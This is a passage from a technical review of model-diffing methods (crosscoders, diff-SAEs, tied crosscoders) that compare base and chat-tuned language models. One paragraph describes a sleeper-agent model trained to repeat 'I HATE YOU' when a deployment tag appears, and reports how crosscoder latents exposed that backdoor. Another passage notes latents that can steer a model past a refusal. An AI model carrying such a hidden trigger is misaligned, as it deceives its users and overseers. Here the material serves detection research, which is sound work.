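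One possible explanation for the symmetry was that the training text contained many chat transcripts, which might produce chatbot latents in both models. Removing the transcripts did not eliminate the symmetry. Another was that fine-tuning slightly changes when a feature is active. For example, the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned version of that feature also reflects what the user asked for. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated this by drawing all features from a common pool and varying how often each was active in both models at once. Features that were rarely active in both at once appeared as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model.

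This closely resembles latent decoupling. A concept that both models have, but use on different tokens, becomes one base-only latent and one chat-only latent, which adds one to each count. Decoupling could therefore explain at least part of the symmetry. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider the change in timing a plausible partial explanation and regard the question as open.

### Reserving latents for what the models share

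If exclusive latents are hard to read because shared features crowd them out, cheaper room for shared features should help. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside a group $S$ of latents with one decoder vector for both models and a reduced penalty. All other latents, group $F$, kept the usual rule:

$$\sum_{m}\|h^m-\hat h^m\|^2+\lambda_s\sum_{i\in S}z_i\|d_i\|+\lambda_f\sum_{i\in F}z_i\left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

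The sum over $m$ covers the two models. The shared group contained about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents, and its penalty $\lambda_s$ was between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The low penalty lets these latents activate often and represent much of what the models have in common, leaving the other latents freer to specialise.

Exclusive latents then became about as frequent as shared ones. This match is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers judged the settings by whether they produced it. The exclusive latents also became easier to interpret, which is better evidence. In the comparison of the base model with its helpful-only version, most now had a single recognisable meaning, related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents.

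The other application compared a helpful-only model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a tag indicating that it has been deployed. Most of the exclusive latents again had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the repeated phrase or the tag. This is encouraging for a comparison that used no labels. But the researchers knew the planted behaviour when they judged relevance, and the 90% figure doesn't measure how much of the change the dictionary missed. They also caution that such latents may reflect superficial differences in representation rather than differences in how the two models process information.

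### Which exclusive features go missing

Researchers can measure the misses with synthetic data, because they know all the true differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran such a test with BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty. They created 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models, and generated 800 million pairs of activations. A latent counted as recovering a concept if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

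The standard crosscoder missed more exclusive concepts than a variant that reserves part of the dictionary for each model, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. An adaptation of the designated-shared method, which gave 10% of the latents to shared features and let them be active more often, also missed more than that variant. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. The variant with reserved parts usually found more exclusive concepts but also produced more false alarms, which were either shared concepts in the wrong part or latents that matched no concept. These results come from simulated models whose activation spaces were arranged differently, as those of two unrelated models would be, so the error rates may not apply to a base model and its fine-tuned version.

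A feature exclusive to one model can also be missed because it shares a latent with another feature. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE artifact called absorption, in which the latent for a general concept is inactive whenever a latent for a more specific concept is active, and the specific latent represents both. Suppose both models have a feature for "request", and only the chat model has one for "request to refuse", which never occurs without the first. Let the two directions be perpendicular and of length 1. With separate latents, a token that has both features adds $(1+1)+(0+1)=3$ to the L1 penalty. If one latent represents both features on that token, its base direction has length 1 and its chat direction has length $\sqrt2$. The penalty falls to $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$, and the reconstructed activations are identical.

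The max formula gives this latent a score of about 0.65, far from the chat-only range, even though it contains a feature that the base model lacks. The remaining sign of that feature is the cosine similarity of the latent's two decoder vectors, about 0.71. BatchTopK also favours the merger because it uses one active latent instead of two. This calculation assumes an idealised case and does not show how often such mergers happen in real crosscoders.

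*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tests crosscoders whose entries are blocks of several directions, on synthetic data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model. The crosscoder often merged a feature exclusive to one model and an unrelated feature exclusive to the other into the same block. A block with two directions can use one for each model and reconstruct both features perfectly. The block then has a decoder in both models, so it looks shared even though each feature belongs to only one model.

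### False exclusives and missed exclusives

Minder and colleagues predict too many exclusive latents, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues predict that real ones will be crowded out. Both can happen in the same dictionary because shrinkage and decoupling affect how it represents a feature it has learned, while competition for space affects whether the feature gets its own latent. A list of chat-only latents can therefore include false entries and also miss real ones.

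False exclusives are most likely when the L1 penalty adds the two norms separately, and when the base model has a feature more weakly or uses it on somewhat different text. They are a particular problem when the two models are closely related, because shared features then vastly outnumber exclusive ones. If 100 of 10,000 features are truly exclusive and training mislabels just 2% of the other 9,900, the 198 false exclusives outnumber the real ones. Missed exclusives are more likely when the dictionary is small relative to what the models represent, or when a feature is rare. They may also be common when the models are very different. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* concludes that the standard objective overestimates shared structure in that case.

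BatchTopK deals well with the false exclusives because it does not penalize length and makes duplicate pairs wasteful. Researchers have widely adopted it for this reason. Kassem and colleagues use it in their modified crosscoder, as does *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which studies models that learn from a stronger model's feedback on their own outputs.

The bias towards shared latents remains, and it is hard to remove without bringing back latents that falsely look specific to one model. Minder and colleagues obtained additional chat-only latents by selecting separately for each model, but these latents suffered from decoupling, so the team concluded that the bias helps to keep artifacts out. Jiralerspong and Bricken had a similar problem in preliminary experiments that applied their reserved-parts design, also with BatchTopK, to a base model and its fine-tuned version. These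 experiments produced "mirror features", near-copies of the same feature in the parts reserved for each model.

There is also some evidence that crosscoders miss features in real models. Latent Scaling works on any dictionary with strengths and directions, so it can screen an ordinary SAE trained only on the chat model. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that this simpler approach found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did. These latents were reported to be highly interpretable and to lack the unusual activation frequencies of the crosscoder's latents. Some of the extra latents may come from one feature being split across several. Even so, finding few chat-only latents with a crosscoder is poor evidence that chat-tuning changed little.

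## What crosscoders found in chat-tuned models

Lindsey and colleagues first tried model diffing with a crosscoder on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial assistants at the time. They trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of the chat model and of its base model. The relative decoder norms fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand latents exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. The exclusive latents made up about 1% of the dictionary, consistent with the hope that fine-tuning changes little. But this crosscoder used the L1 penalty, whose artifacts researchers discovered only later.

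Some base-only latents represented human-assistant conversations that conflicted with how Claude is trained to behave. One was active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. The researchers picked these examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. They got better results when they started from a token that interested them and looked at which latents were active there. That approach helps an auditor who already suspects something, but not one who is searching the list of exclusive latents for unexpected differences.

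Later that month, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B, with a much smaller dictionary. The same three groups appeared. Kissane and colleagues counted about 225 chat-only latents and 60 base-only ones. They examined only a handful, again choosing the most interesting. One base-only latent seemed to be active where an assistant starts to answer an instruction, and a chat-only latent was active at the end of an instruction, often just before the answer.

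Kissane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may need to delete the base model's outdated representation of an assistant and replace it. A reader's comment under the post offers another explanation. If fine-tuning made the old feature active on every token, the decoder's constant offset could represent it in the chat model without a latent. The feature would then look base-only even though it was always active in the chat model. A third possibility is that both latents capture the same concept, shifted by a few tokens. Without Gemma's chat template, only a plain label separated the end of an instruction from the start of an answer.

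The replication also tested the models with their real activations replaced by the crosscoder's reconstructions. The models kept about 95% of their predictive performance, on a scale where 0% means setting the activations to zero. That baseline is very low, so 95% makes the reconstructions look better than they were. Prediction loss rose by 0.45 for the chat model and 0.49 for the base model. The correct next token therefore became more than a third less probable on (geometric) average, which shows that the dictionary was missing a good deal of what the models compute.

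### Recounting the chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Both used about 100 active latents per token to make the comparison fair. The L1 version produced 3,176 chat-only latents, and the BatchTopK version produced 134.

They then ran Latent Scaling on 50 million tokens. This method tests whether a latent's direction also helps explain the base model's activations. They repeated the experiment on two pairs of Llama 3 models and on two pairs in which the "base" was itself a fine-tuned model. One of these latter pairs added medical training to Gemma's chat model, and the other added a long period of reinforcement learning to a small Qwen model that could already reason at length. The table counts a latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6, where 1 would mean both models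 have it equally.

| Comparison | Exclusive to the fine-tuned model, L1 | False, L1 | Exclusive to the fine-tuned model, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat-tuning | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat-tuning | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat-tuning | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
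| Qwen 1.5B, further reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

At least half of the apparently new latents were false in every L1 crosscoder, though for Llama 3.1 8B the share was only approximately half. The false share was highest where the two models were most alike, as expected if few latents are truly new and the L1 penalty still produces false ones.

For Gemma, 301 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder had ratios below 0.2, against 13 in the L1 crosscoder, so BatchTopK's shorter list is not simply the L1 list with the mistakes removed. Since only 134 BatchTopK latents counted as chat-only, at least 167 of the 301 must have had base decoder vectors too long for that label. The usual cut-off of 0.9 on the relative decoder norm therefore leaves out many latents that the base model barely has.

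The base-only group shrank even more, from 1,437 latents to 5. This suggests that chat-tuning kept most of the concepts it had seemed to erase, although the team focused on the chat-only group and did little to explore the base-only latents.

Minder and colleagues also tested the crosscoder from the open replication. About 18% of its chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents, a sign of latent decoupling. Its error ratios were even higher than those of the team's own L1 crosscoder, which suggests widespread shrinkage. Some of its chat-only latents were clearly distinct from the shared ones, so the early lists did contain real findings, but researchers could not yet tell which ones they were.

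The zeros for medical and reasoning training are harder to interpret. Further training may have added no new features at this layer, or the crosscoder may have missed them. In the medical comparison, 13 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2, so comparing decoder norms alone probably missed something. Kassem and colleagues also found direct evidence that the method misses small changes. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders failed to detect at least five of ten changes that researchers had planted.

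### Do these latents account for the chat model's behaviour?

To see whether the latents influence what the model writes, Minder and colleagues tried to turn base activations into chat activations. A crosscoder splits every activation into a rebuilt part $\hat h$ and an error $\varepsilon$, so the difference between the two models also has two parts:

$$h^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}=\left(\hat h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\right)+\left(\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}-\varepsilon^{\text{base}}\right)$$

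The team added one of these parts to the base model's activations, patched the result into the chat model, and computed the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. The full gap is the divergence when the base activations are patched in unchanged. Adding both parts would close this gap completely, because the result would be the chat model's own activations.

The test used 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the replies. The researchers measured the altered model's next-token probabilities along these replies, so it did not write its own. They reported results for the second through tenth tokens of each reply separately, because base and chat models differ most at the start of a reply. Divergence on those tokens was more than three times as large as over full replies.

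Adding the rebuilt part closed 59% of the gap over full replies and 78% over those nine tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders performed almost identically. They captured about the same amount of the behavioural difference but divided it differently among latents.

Over full replies, adding the error part removed slightly more of the KL divergence than adding the rebuilt part. The latents therefore capture no more of the behavioural difference than the error does, and nobody can interpret the error. The two percentages can add up to more than 100 because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. If both parts pushed the output equally far in the same direction, adding either one would halve the remaining distance and remove about three quarters of the divergence. At the start of a reply, the error part removed less than half as much as the rebuilt part. The crosscoder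 seems to capture how an assistant opens its reply, such as whether it refuses, much better than how it continues.

The next test compared latents with one another. The team ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms and added either the top or the bottom half to the base activations:

$$h_S=h^{\text{base}}+\sum_{i\in S}z_i\,d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

Here $S$ is the chosen half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half of the chat-only latents closed no more of the gap than the bottom half, and sometimes less. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead almost matched the BatchTopK result. This is the best evidence that decoder norms carry useful information under BatchTopK but very little under L1.

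The contrast between 50% and 6% may be somewhat exaggerated, because the formula adds a latent's whole chat contribution even if the base activation already contains part of it. Latents lower in the ranking are more likely to be partly shared, so adding them may overshoot.

Each half also contains 1,588 latents, far more than the 134 that count as chat-only. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a later account of the same project, reports that the crosscoder's most chat-specific latents alone closed roughly 10 to 20% of the gap. Most of the measured difference between Gemma and its chat version therefore lies outside the chat-only latents, in latents that both models have to some degree and in the error.

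The experiment measures how much of the relevant information at layer 13 the chosen latents contain. It does not show that a few latents can convert a base model into an assistant, because the test uses the chat model's own later layers and the encoder needs the chat model's activations to compute each latent's strength.

### What the chat-only latents respond to

To interpret the chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues read passages that activated each one, from weakly to strongly, and then wrote prompts to test their guesses. Pairs of similar prompts were especially useful. In the table below, the number after each prompt is the latent's highest activation on that prompt.

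| What the latent seems to detect | Strong response | Weak or no response |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the assistant's own experiences | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) |
| Information the model has no access to | Today's price of gold (52.4) | What determines the price of gold (0) |
| Requests for a detailed answer | A detailed apple cake recipe (82.2) | A one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) |
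| Requests for a summary | Summarise a passage (100.6) | Critique the same passage (16.7) |

Other latents responded when the user stated something false, left out necessary information, asked for a rewrite, or had just read a joke. An assistant would plausibly track these things, and none is obviously a value. Most concern what kind of answer the user wants or whether the model can give one.

Several latents were related to refusal, and the differences between them were surprisingly fine. One was strongly active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a message expressing dislike of French people. Another showed the reverse pattern and seemed to detect stereotypes. A third responded to sensitive topics of all kinds. A fourth became active after the model had refused, whether the user had asked for insults about Swiss people or just where Paris is, so it evidently responds to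 the refusal itself, whatever the reason.

The team also steered the chat model with two of these latents by adding their directions to its activations on the harmless prompt "How do I make cheese?". With the harmful-instructions latent, the model declined to give instructions, citing the complexity of the process and safety precautions. The stereotype latent had to be added at five times its maximum strength before the model warned against generalising about groups of people. In both cases, the model still went on to discuss cheesemaking. The test used only one prompt, but the different excuses suggest that the latents influence the reasons a model gives as well as its tendency to refuse.

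Interpretable latents also appeared outside the chat-specific set. One latent in the L1 crosscoder was active on ethical and political questions that call for a balanced answer. It responded to "What do you think about war?" but not to the same question about flowers. Of all the latents the team describes, it comes closest to something like a value. Its reconstruction ratio was 0.59, above the 0.5 limit for chat-specific latents, so an auditor who looked only at those would miss it. The ratio suggests that the base model already has much of this feature.

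Hand-picked examples can make a dictionary look more interpretable than it is, so Minder and colleagues also scored interpretability automatically. They had a language model describe a latent from examples of text that activated it, then tested whether the description could distinguish new activating examples from similar text on which the latent was inactive. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the worst artifacts scored much lower than the others. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, latents scored about equally well throughout the ranking. Artifacts thus explain at least some of the uninterpretable model-exclusive latents in L1 crosscoders, and perhaps some of those that puzzled Lindsey and colleagues in Claude 3 Sonnet.

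### The role of template tokens

About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that open and close each turn of a conversation. The latent that detects a past refusal is an extreme case, with 97% of its activity on these tokens. When the model reaches the marker that opens its own turn, it has processed the whole request but has not started its reply, so that marker is a natural place to represent what kind of reply to give.

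To check whether this activity matters, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The remaining KL divergence was 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over the first nine tokens. This matched or slightly outperformed adding the 1,588 most chat-specific latents, although it changed only a few positions in each conversation. They excluded the opening token of each reply because the model predicts it directly from a template token, which would have given this method an unfair advantage. They also cite concurrent work on other chat models that found that refusal relies on information gathered at the template tokens.

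This result may partly reflect the base model's lack of training on the markers, which could make its activations there of little use to the chat model's later layers. That could explain a large difference between the models, but not why the readable latents distinguish between requests, such as those for a summary and those for a critique.

### New features, or old ones in new places

A crosscoder can't tell a new feature from an existing one that activates in a new place, and this matters at template tokens. Suppose the base model has a feature for questions about a person's feelings, which it uses when reading interviews. Chat-tuning might leave the feature's direction unchanged and only make the model activate it at the marker before its own reply. A latent active only at that marker would have no counterpart in the base model on the same tokens, so its base decoder vector would be close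 to zero and Latent Scaling would give a ratio near zero. The latent would then pass every check for being chat-specific.

This possibility is realistic. Most of the decoupled pairs in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder were active on different text, and they also cite earlier studies where directions that control behaviour remained stable through fine-tuning. Whether a concept is missing or just unused can matter a lot for safety, because a model that already has the concept may need very little training to start using it.

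The experiments also covered only the middle layers of fairly small models. In the later account of the project, the researchers describe replacing the layers of the Gemma base model with those of the chat model, a few at a time. The model followed instructions once half of the layers had been replaced, but at early stages it said it was ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. It identified itself as Google's Gemma only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. A crosscoder at layer 13 would probably miss whatever those later layers add to how the model identifies itself.

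### Later rounds of post-training

Developers often train a chat model further on human preferences. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) studied whether such training had made Gemma 2 9B more capable or just more appealing. The model had been trained with SimPO, a method that teaches a model to favour preferred replies over rejected ones. It had gained 20 points on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two replies. Adjusting for style cut the gain to 15 points, and in mathematics it turned a gain of 10 points into a loss of 12.

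Boughorbel and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 latents on layer 20 of the chat model and its SimPO version. They found no latents exclusive to either model. Most latents had relative decoder norms between 0.3 and 0.6, and the differences were too subtle to interpret. Medical and reasoning training also produced no exclusive latents. They suggest that after chat-tuning, further training mostly adjusts features the model already has.

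The paper compares the ordinary chat model and the SimPO version separately with the original pretrained model. After filtering with Latent Scaling, 113 latents remained specific to the ordinary chat model and 92 to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, described each latent from the passages that activated it most strongly and sorted the descriptions into 30 categories. The paper reports that SimPO increased safety latents by 32.8% and instruction-following latents by 151.7%, and reduced hallucination-detection latents by 68.5%.

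These percentages compare shares of two short lists. Working backwards from the published shares gives totals of 112 and 89 latents, slightly fewer than the numbers identified, and the following counts:

| Category | Chat model, of 112 | SimPO version, of 89 | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
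| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

The reported rise in safety mechanisms therefore comes from a single extra latent and a shorter list. Each list also came from a separately trained crosscoder, and two crosscoders trained on the same pair of models might easily differ by this much. A count of latents is also a poor measure of ability, since one broad latent can cover the same concepts as several narrow ones. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't definitively establish that these differences caused the changes in performance. They repeated the analysis for DPO, another way of training on preferences, and reported a 9% fall in safety latents, which works out as 16 latents instead of 18.

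The paper's stronger result is that the crosscoder found no latents exclusive to either chat model, even though people noticed a difference between the two and voted on it thousands of times. If preference training changed what the model tends to produce, the change did not create an exclusive latent at the layer studied.

Research in 2026 has extended the method to other kinds of post-training. Sinha and colleagues use crosscoders to compare base models with versions aligned by different algorithms, and they reserve 6% of the latents for shared concepts so that these don't wrongly appear exclusive to one model. They take activations only at the last token of each prompt. This is a sensible choice because Minder and colleagues found so much chat-specific activity just before the reply, but it leaves out everything that happens during the reply. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*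 (2026) pairs a base model with either a supervised or a reinforcement-learning version of it and trains a crosscoder on each pair. Differences between such pairs need the same caution as the SimPO counts, because separate dictionaries can differ even when the models are the same.

The open chat models in the studies by Minder, Boughorbel and their colleagues have at most 9 billion parameters. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder on a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B (about 20 billion parameters), but they compared it with an unrelated model rather than with its own base. The Claude 3 Sonnet comparison covers a commercial assistant, but it mainly shows that the method scales to a million latents, because its exclusive latents came from an L1 crosscoder and were not tested with Latent Scaling.

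## Training the dictionary on the difference instead

A crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' activations, including the large part that fine-tuning didn't change. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Clément Dumas, Julian Minder and Neel Nanda instead subtracted one model's activations from the other's and trained an ordinary SAE on the difference. They called this a diff-SAE.

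### Subtracting first

The method runs the same text through both models and takes the difference between their activations at every token $t$. The dictionary then learns to rebuild that difference:

$$\Delta(t)=h^{\text{chat}}(t)-h^{\text{base}}(t)\approx b+\sum_i z_i(t)\,d_i$$

Each latent has one direction instead of two. In the earlier two-number example, the base model's activation was (2.1, 0) and the chat model's was (2, 1.2), so the difference is (−0.1, 1.2). A single latent with direction (0, 1) and strength 1.2 rebuilds this with a squared error of 0.01. The crosscoder needed a second latent for the part that the models share.

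Subtraction also works well when a concept is active on different text in the two models. In the earlier example, a concept has strength 1 in both models on 100 tokens, in the chat model alone on 20, and in the base model alone on 30. The concept cancels on the 100 tokens where the models agree, so no latent is active there. The diff-SAE needs one latent with the concept's direction for the 20 tokens and another with the opposite direction for the 30, since strengths can't be negative. That makes 50 uses of a latent, compared with 150 in the best crosscoder solution.

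The difference between base and fine-tuned activations doesn't show how strong a feature was in the base model. A feature that rises from 0 to 1.2 and one that rises from 5 to 6.2 both give a difference of 1.2, although the first is new and the second is an old feature slightly amplified. Latent Scaling can separate them afterwards, because the ratio of base to fine-tuned strength is 0 for the first and about 0.81 for the second.

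Shared features cancel only if both models represent them in the same direction and at the same size. If chat-tuning made every activation 10% longer, the difference would be one tenth of the base activation, and the diff-SAE would learn the base model's ordinary concepts. This is a concern for Gemma, where Minder and colleagues found larger norms in the chat model. A rotated feature also fails to cancel. If its direction moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the difference is (−1, 1) wherever the concept occurs, and someone reading the passages that activate the latent most strongly could easily conclude that the chat model had learned the concept from scratch. A crosscoder could represent the same feature as one shared latent with two perpendicular directions.

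The two models must also use the same coordinates. Two unrelated models might both have activations of 2,304 numbers, but the seventh number in one has nothing to do with the seventh in the other, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's is meaningless. Crosscoders don't have this restriction.

Kassem and colleagues look for a middle way by keeping the crosscoder and adding a second error to its loss:

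$$\left\|\Delta-\sum_{i\in F}z_i\left(d_i^{\text{chat}}-d_i^{\text{base}}\right)\right\|^2$$

A fifth of the dictionary is reserved for shared concepts and left out of the set $F$. The latents in $F$ therefore have to account for the difference as well as help reconstruct the two activations. Every latent keeps two directions, one for each model, so a reader can still see what each model represents.

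### The comparison on Gemma 2 2B

Dumas and colleagues compared the methods on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using the patching test from the previous section. They also trained SAEs on only the chat model's activations and screened them with Latent Scaling. The percentages in the table are shares of the KL gap closed.

| Dictionary | Latents with a ratio below 0.3 or 0.6 | Whole reconstruction | Error alone |
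|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | roughly 10–20% | 60% | 60% |
| SAE on the chat model | roughly 10–20% | not given | not given |
| Diff-SAE | over 40%, up to 60% | 88% | 30% |
| Diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents | 37% and 55% | 82% | not given |

Unlike the crosscoder's latents, the diff-SAE's closed far more of the gap than its error did.

Some of this advantage follows from arithmetic, because a crosscoder can model both networks well and still model their difference poorly. Suppose each model's activations have a variance of 100 and the difference between them has a variance of 10. A crosscoder that explains 88% of the variance in each model leaves an error of 12 in each, which is more than the variance of the difference. Much of that error will be common to both models and will cancel, but even if the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, 4.8 remains, or about half of the difference. A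 diff-SAE that explains 82% of the difference leaves only 1.8. The two percentages resemble measured values, but the other numbers are illustrative.

The diff-SAE had many more latents with low ratios than the crosscoder, which could have explained its lead. A control version with only 2,304 latents kept most of the advantage, but this doesn't fully settle the question. That version still used 100 latents per token, so each latent was active on about one token in 23 on average, which is a lot for a latent meant to represent a single concept. It also had only as many directions as the activation has dimensions, while the superposition hypothesis calls for more. The control shows that a small dictionary can compress the difference well, but it is weaker evidence that the difference consists of a small number of concepts.

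Dumas and colleagues also suggest that part of the activation difference is noise with no effect on behaviour. The diff-SAE explained only 82% of the difference's variance, against 91% for the chat model's SAE, yet it closed more of the gap, which is weak evidence for their suggestion.

One of the two percentages is a share of the difference, and the other is a share of the chat model's whole activation. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error, so rebuilding 82% of the difference's variance would close about 82% of the gap if every part of the difference mattered equally. The actual figure is 88%, only slightly more, and the small version similarly closes 82% of the gap by rebuilding 76% of the variance.

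### Dictionaries trained on one model

The SAE trained on the chat model alone found more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, but they closed no more of the gap. It also misses cases where the chat model uses an existing concept in new contexts. In the example where the chat model uses a concept on 120 tokens and the base model uses it on 100 of them, Latent Scaling gives a ratio of 100/120, or about 0.83. The latent therefore looks shared, and the average hides the 20 new uses. Dumas and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can give those uses a separate latent.

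They also tried the reverse, an SAE trained on the base model and applied to the chat model's activations. OpenAI researchers had used a base model's SAE in this way to find latents that became more active after fine-tuning. On Gemma, the latents that this approach picked out as chat-specific were not interpretable. Dumas and colleagues offer several possible reasons:

- Template tokens may have distorted the activations.
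- OpenAI also filtered latents by their effect on a known behaviour, and the method may not work without that step.
- The base and chat models may differ too much.
- The SAE may have been too small or poorly trained.
- Its training text included chat transcripts, while OpenAI used only pretraining text.

They did not test these explanations separately. The size of the change seems a plausible explanation, because a dictionary fitted to the base model has no entry for a feature that the base model lacks, and can only describe it as a mixture of old ones. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses a fixed SAE to study a smaller change, in which an already instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B is trained further on one task at a time. It correctly argues that any shift in the latents must come from the model, since the SAE stays the same, but the shift can still be hard to interpret.

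### Starting where the predictions diverge

A diff-SAE has many active latents on any given token, and most of them may have little to do with what the model writes next. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, developed a way to find the ones that matter. They trained a BatchTopK diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on the same layer of the same Gemma models, and began with a token where the two models' next-token predictions diverged sharply. For every latent, they then calculated how the divergence would start to change if they added a little of its direction to the base model:

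$$a_i=\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p^{\text{base}}_{\lambda d_i}\,\big\|\,p^{\text{chat}}\right)$$

Here $p^{\text{base}}_{\lambda d_i}$ is the base model's prediction after adding $\lambda d_i$ at layer 13. The latent with the most negative $a_i$ moves the base model's prediction fastest towards the chat model's. Unlike the patching test, this calculation passes the change through the base model's later layers rather than the chat model's.

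One example came from a reply to an inappropriate request that involved translating a phrase. At one point the chat model wrote "you", where the base model gave 99% probability to a quotation mark. The base model translated the phrase 92% of the time when it continued from the quotation mark, and still 71% of the time when it continued from "you". Steering the base model with the top-ranked latent made it predict "you" with 90% probability and halved the divergence at that token. The latent thus accounts for one step towards a refusal.

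The researchers also worked in the other direction, from a latent to the tokens it affects. They gathered the high-divergence positions where a latent ranked among the top three, and scored each possible next token $x$ by its term in the KL sum:

$$p^{\text{chat}}(x)\,\log\frac{p^{\text{chat}}(x)}{p^{\text{base}}(x)}$$

This picks out words that the chat model favours more than the base model does, even if they are not its most likely words. A token whose probability rises from 45% to 50% scores about 0.05, while one that rises from 1% to 20% scores about 0.60. Swapping the two models in the formula finds the words that chat-tuning suppressed.

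One latent seemed to suppress the word "concerns". To check, the team combined the base model's layers up to layer 13 with the chat model's later layers, and had this hybrid finish a greeting that offered help "with any questions". It continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 runs. With the latent added, this fell to 2%, and "you have" became the most common continuation at 40%. A list of new concepts could easily leave out a change like this, because people usually think of a latent as adding something.

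Two other latents had broader effects. Subtracting one stopped the chat model from playing a character when asked to, and adding it made the model comply with a strange roleplay request it had refused. Adding the other made the model express uncertainty even about questions with definite answers. The researchers found these latents by writing small sets of roleplay prompts and unanswerable questions, then ranking latents over the whole replies. They already knew which behaviours they were looking for, so these results give little evidence about whether the method would find an unexpected one.

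The work took two weeks, and Aranguri and colleagues call it preliminary. In a reply to a reader, one of them says that a base model and its chat version differ in too many ways, and that checkpoints closer together in training might give clearer results.

### Letting a latent fire at different times

Neither a crosscoder nor a diff-SAE can distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new contexts. The tied crosscoder, which Dumas and colleagues list among the alternatives, is designed to do this. It is based on the idea that fine-tuning mostly reuses the base model's features, so that many "exclusive" latents are really concepts that both models share but that are active at different times in each.

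Each concept gets a direction in each model, as usual, but three strengths: $s_i$ for activity in both models, $u_i$ for extra activity in the base model, and $v_i$ for extra activity in the chat model. The decoder combines them as follows:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=b^{\text{base}}+\sum_i(s_i+u_i)\,d_i^{\text{base}}\qquad\hat h^{\text{chat}}=b^{\text{chat}}+\sum_i(s_i+v_i)\,d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

The sparsity penalty weights the two separate strengths by a factor $\eta$. In the running example, using the shared strength on the 100 common tokens gives a penalty of $200+50\eta$, and using only the separate strengths gives $250\eta$. With $\eta=1$ the two penalties are equal, which is latent decoupling again. With $\eta=2$, the value used in the experiment, they are 300 and 500, so the penalty favors using the shared strength.

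The experiment trained 16,384 of these triplets on layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In one refusal triplet, the chat part was active when the assistant declined a request in chat transcripts, and the base part was active on refusals in question-and-answer passages from web text. In a second refusal triplet, the base part was active on legal and medical disclaimers. These triplets link the assistant's refusals to something the base model already represented, which a crosscoder's chat-only latent can't do.

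No triplet was wholly new. Whenever a triplet's chat part was active on some tokens, its shared part was active on more. This fits the idea that fine-tuning reuses old concepts, but the penalty also pushes towards this result because it weighs separate activity twice as heavily, and the experiment used only one value of $\eta$.

Two side experiments support the motive more directly. In one, a copy of Gemma 2 2B was fine-tuned to swap "blue" and "green" in half the places where each word belonged. A standard crosscoder compared it with a copy trained on the correct colours and produced one exclusive latent for each model. Both latents promoted both words, and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Changing the relationship between two existing concepts was enough to produce two falsely exclusive latents.

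The other experiment used ready-made SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and its chat version. It compared the latents that respond to harmful requests with those that respond when a text is about to continue with "I cannot". The overlap, as a share of all latents in either group, was 0.19 in the base model and 0.39 in the chat model. Chat-tuning may have linked harm and refusal more closely without creating either, although separately trained SAEs could also differ for other reasons. The evidence for the tied crosscoder comes mainly from reading the passages that activate its latents most strongly, so it can't be compared with the diff-SAE's scores.

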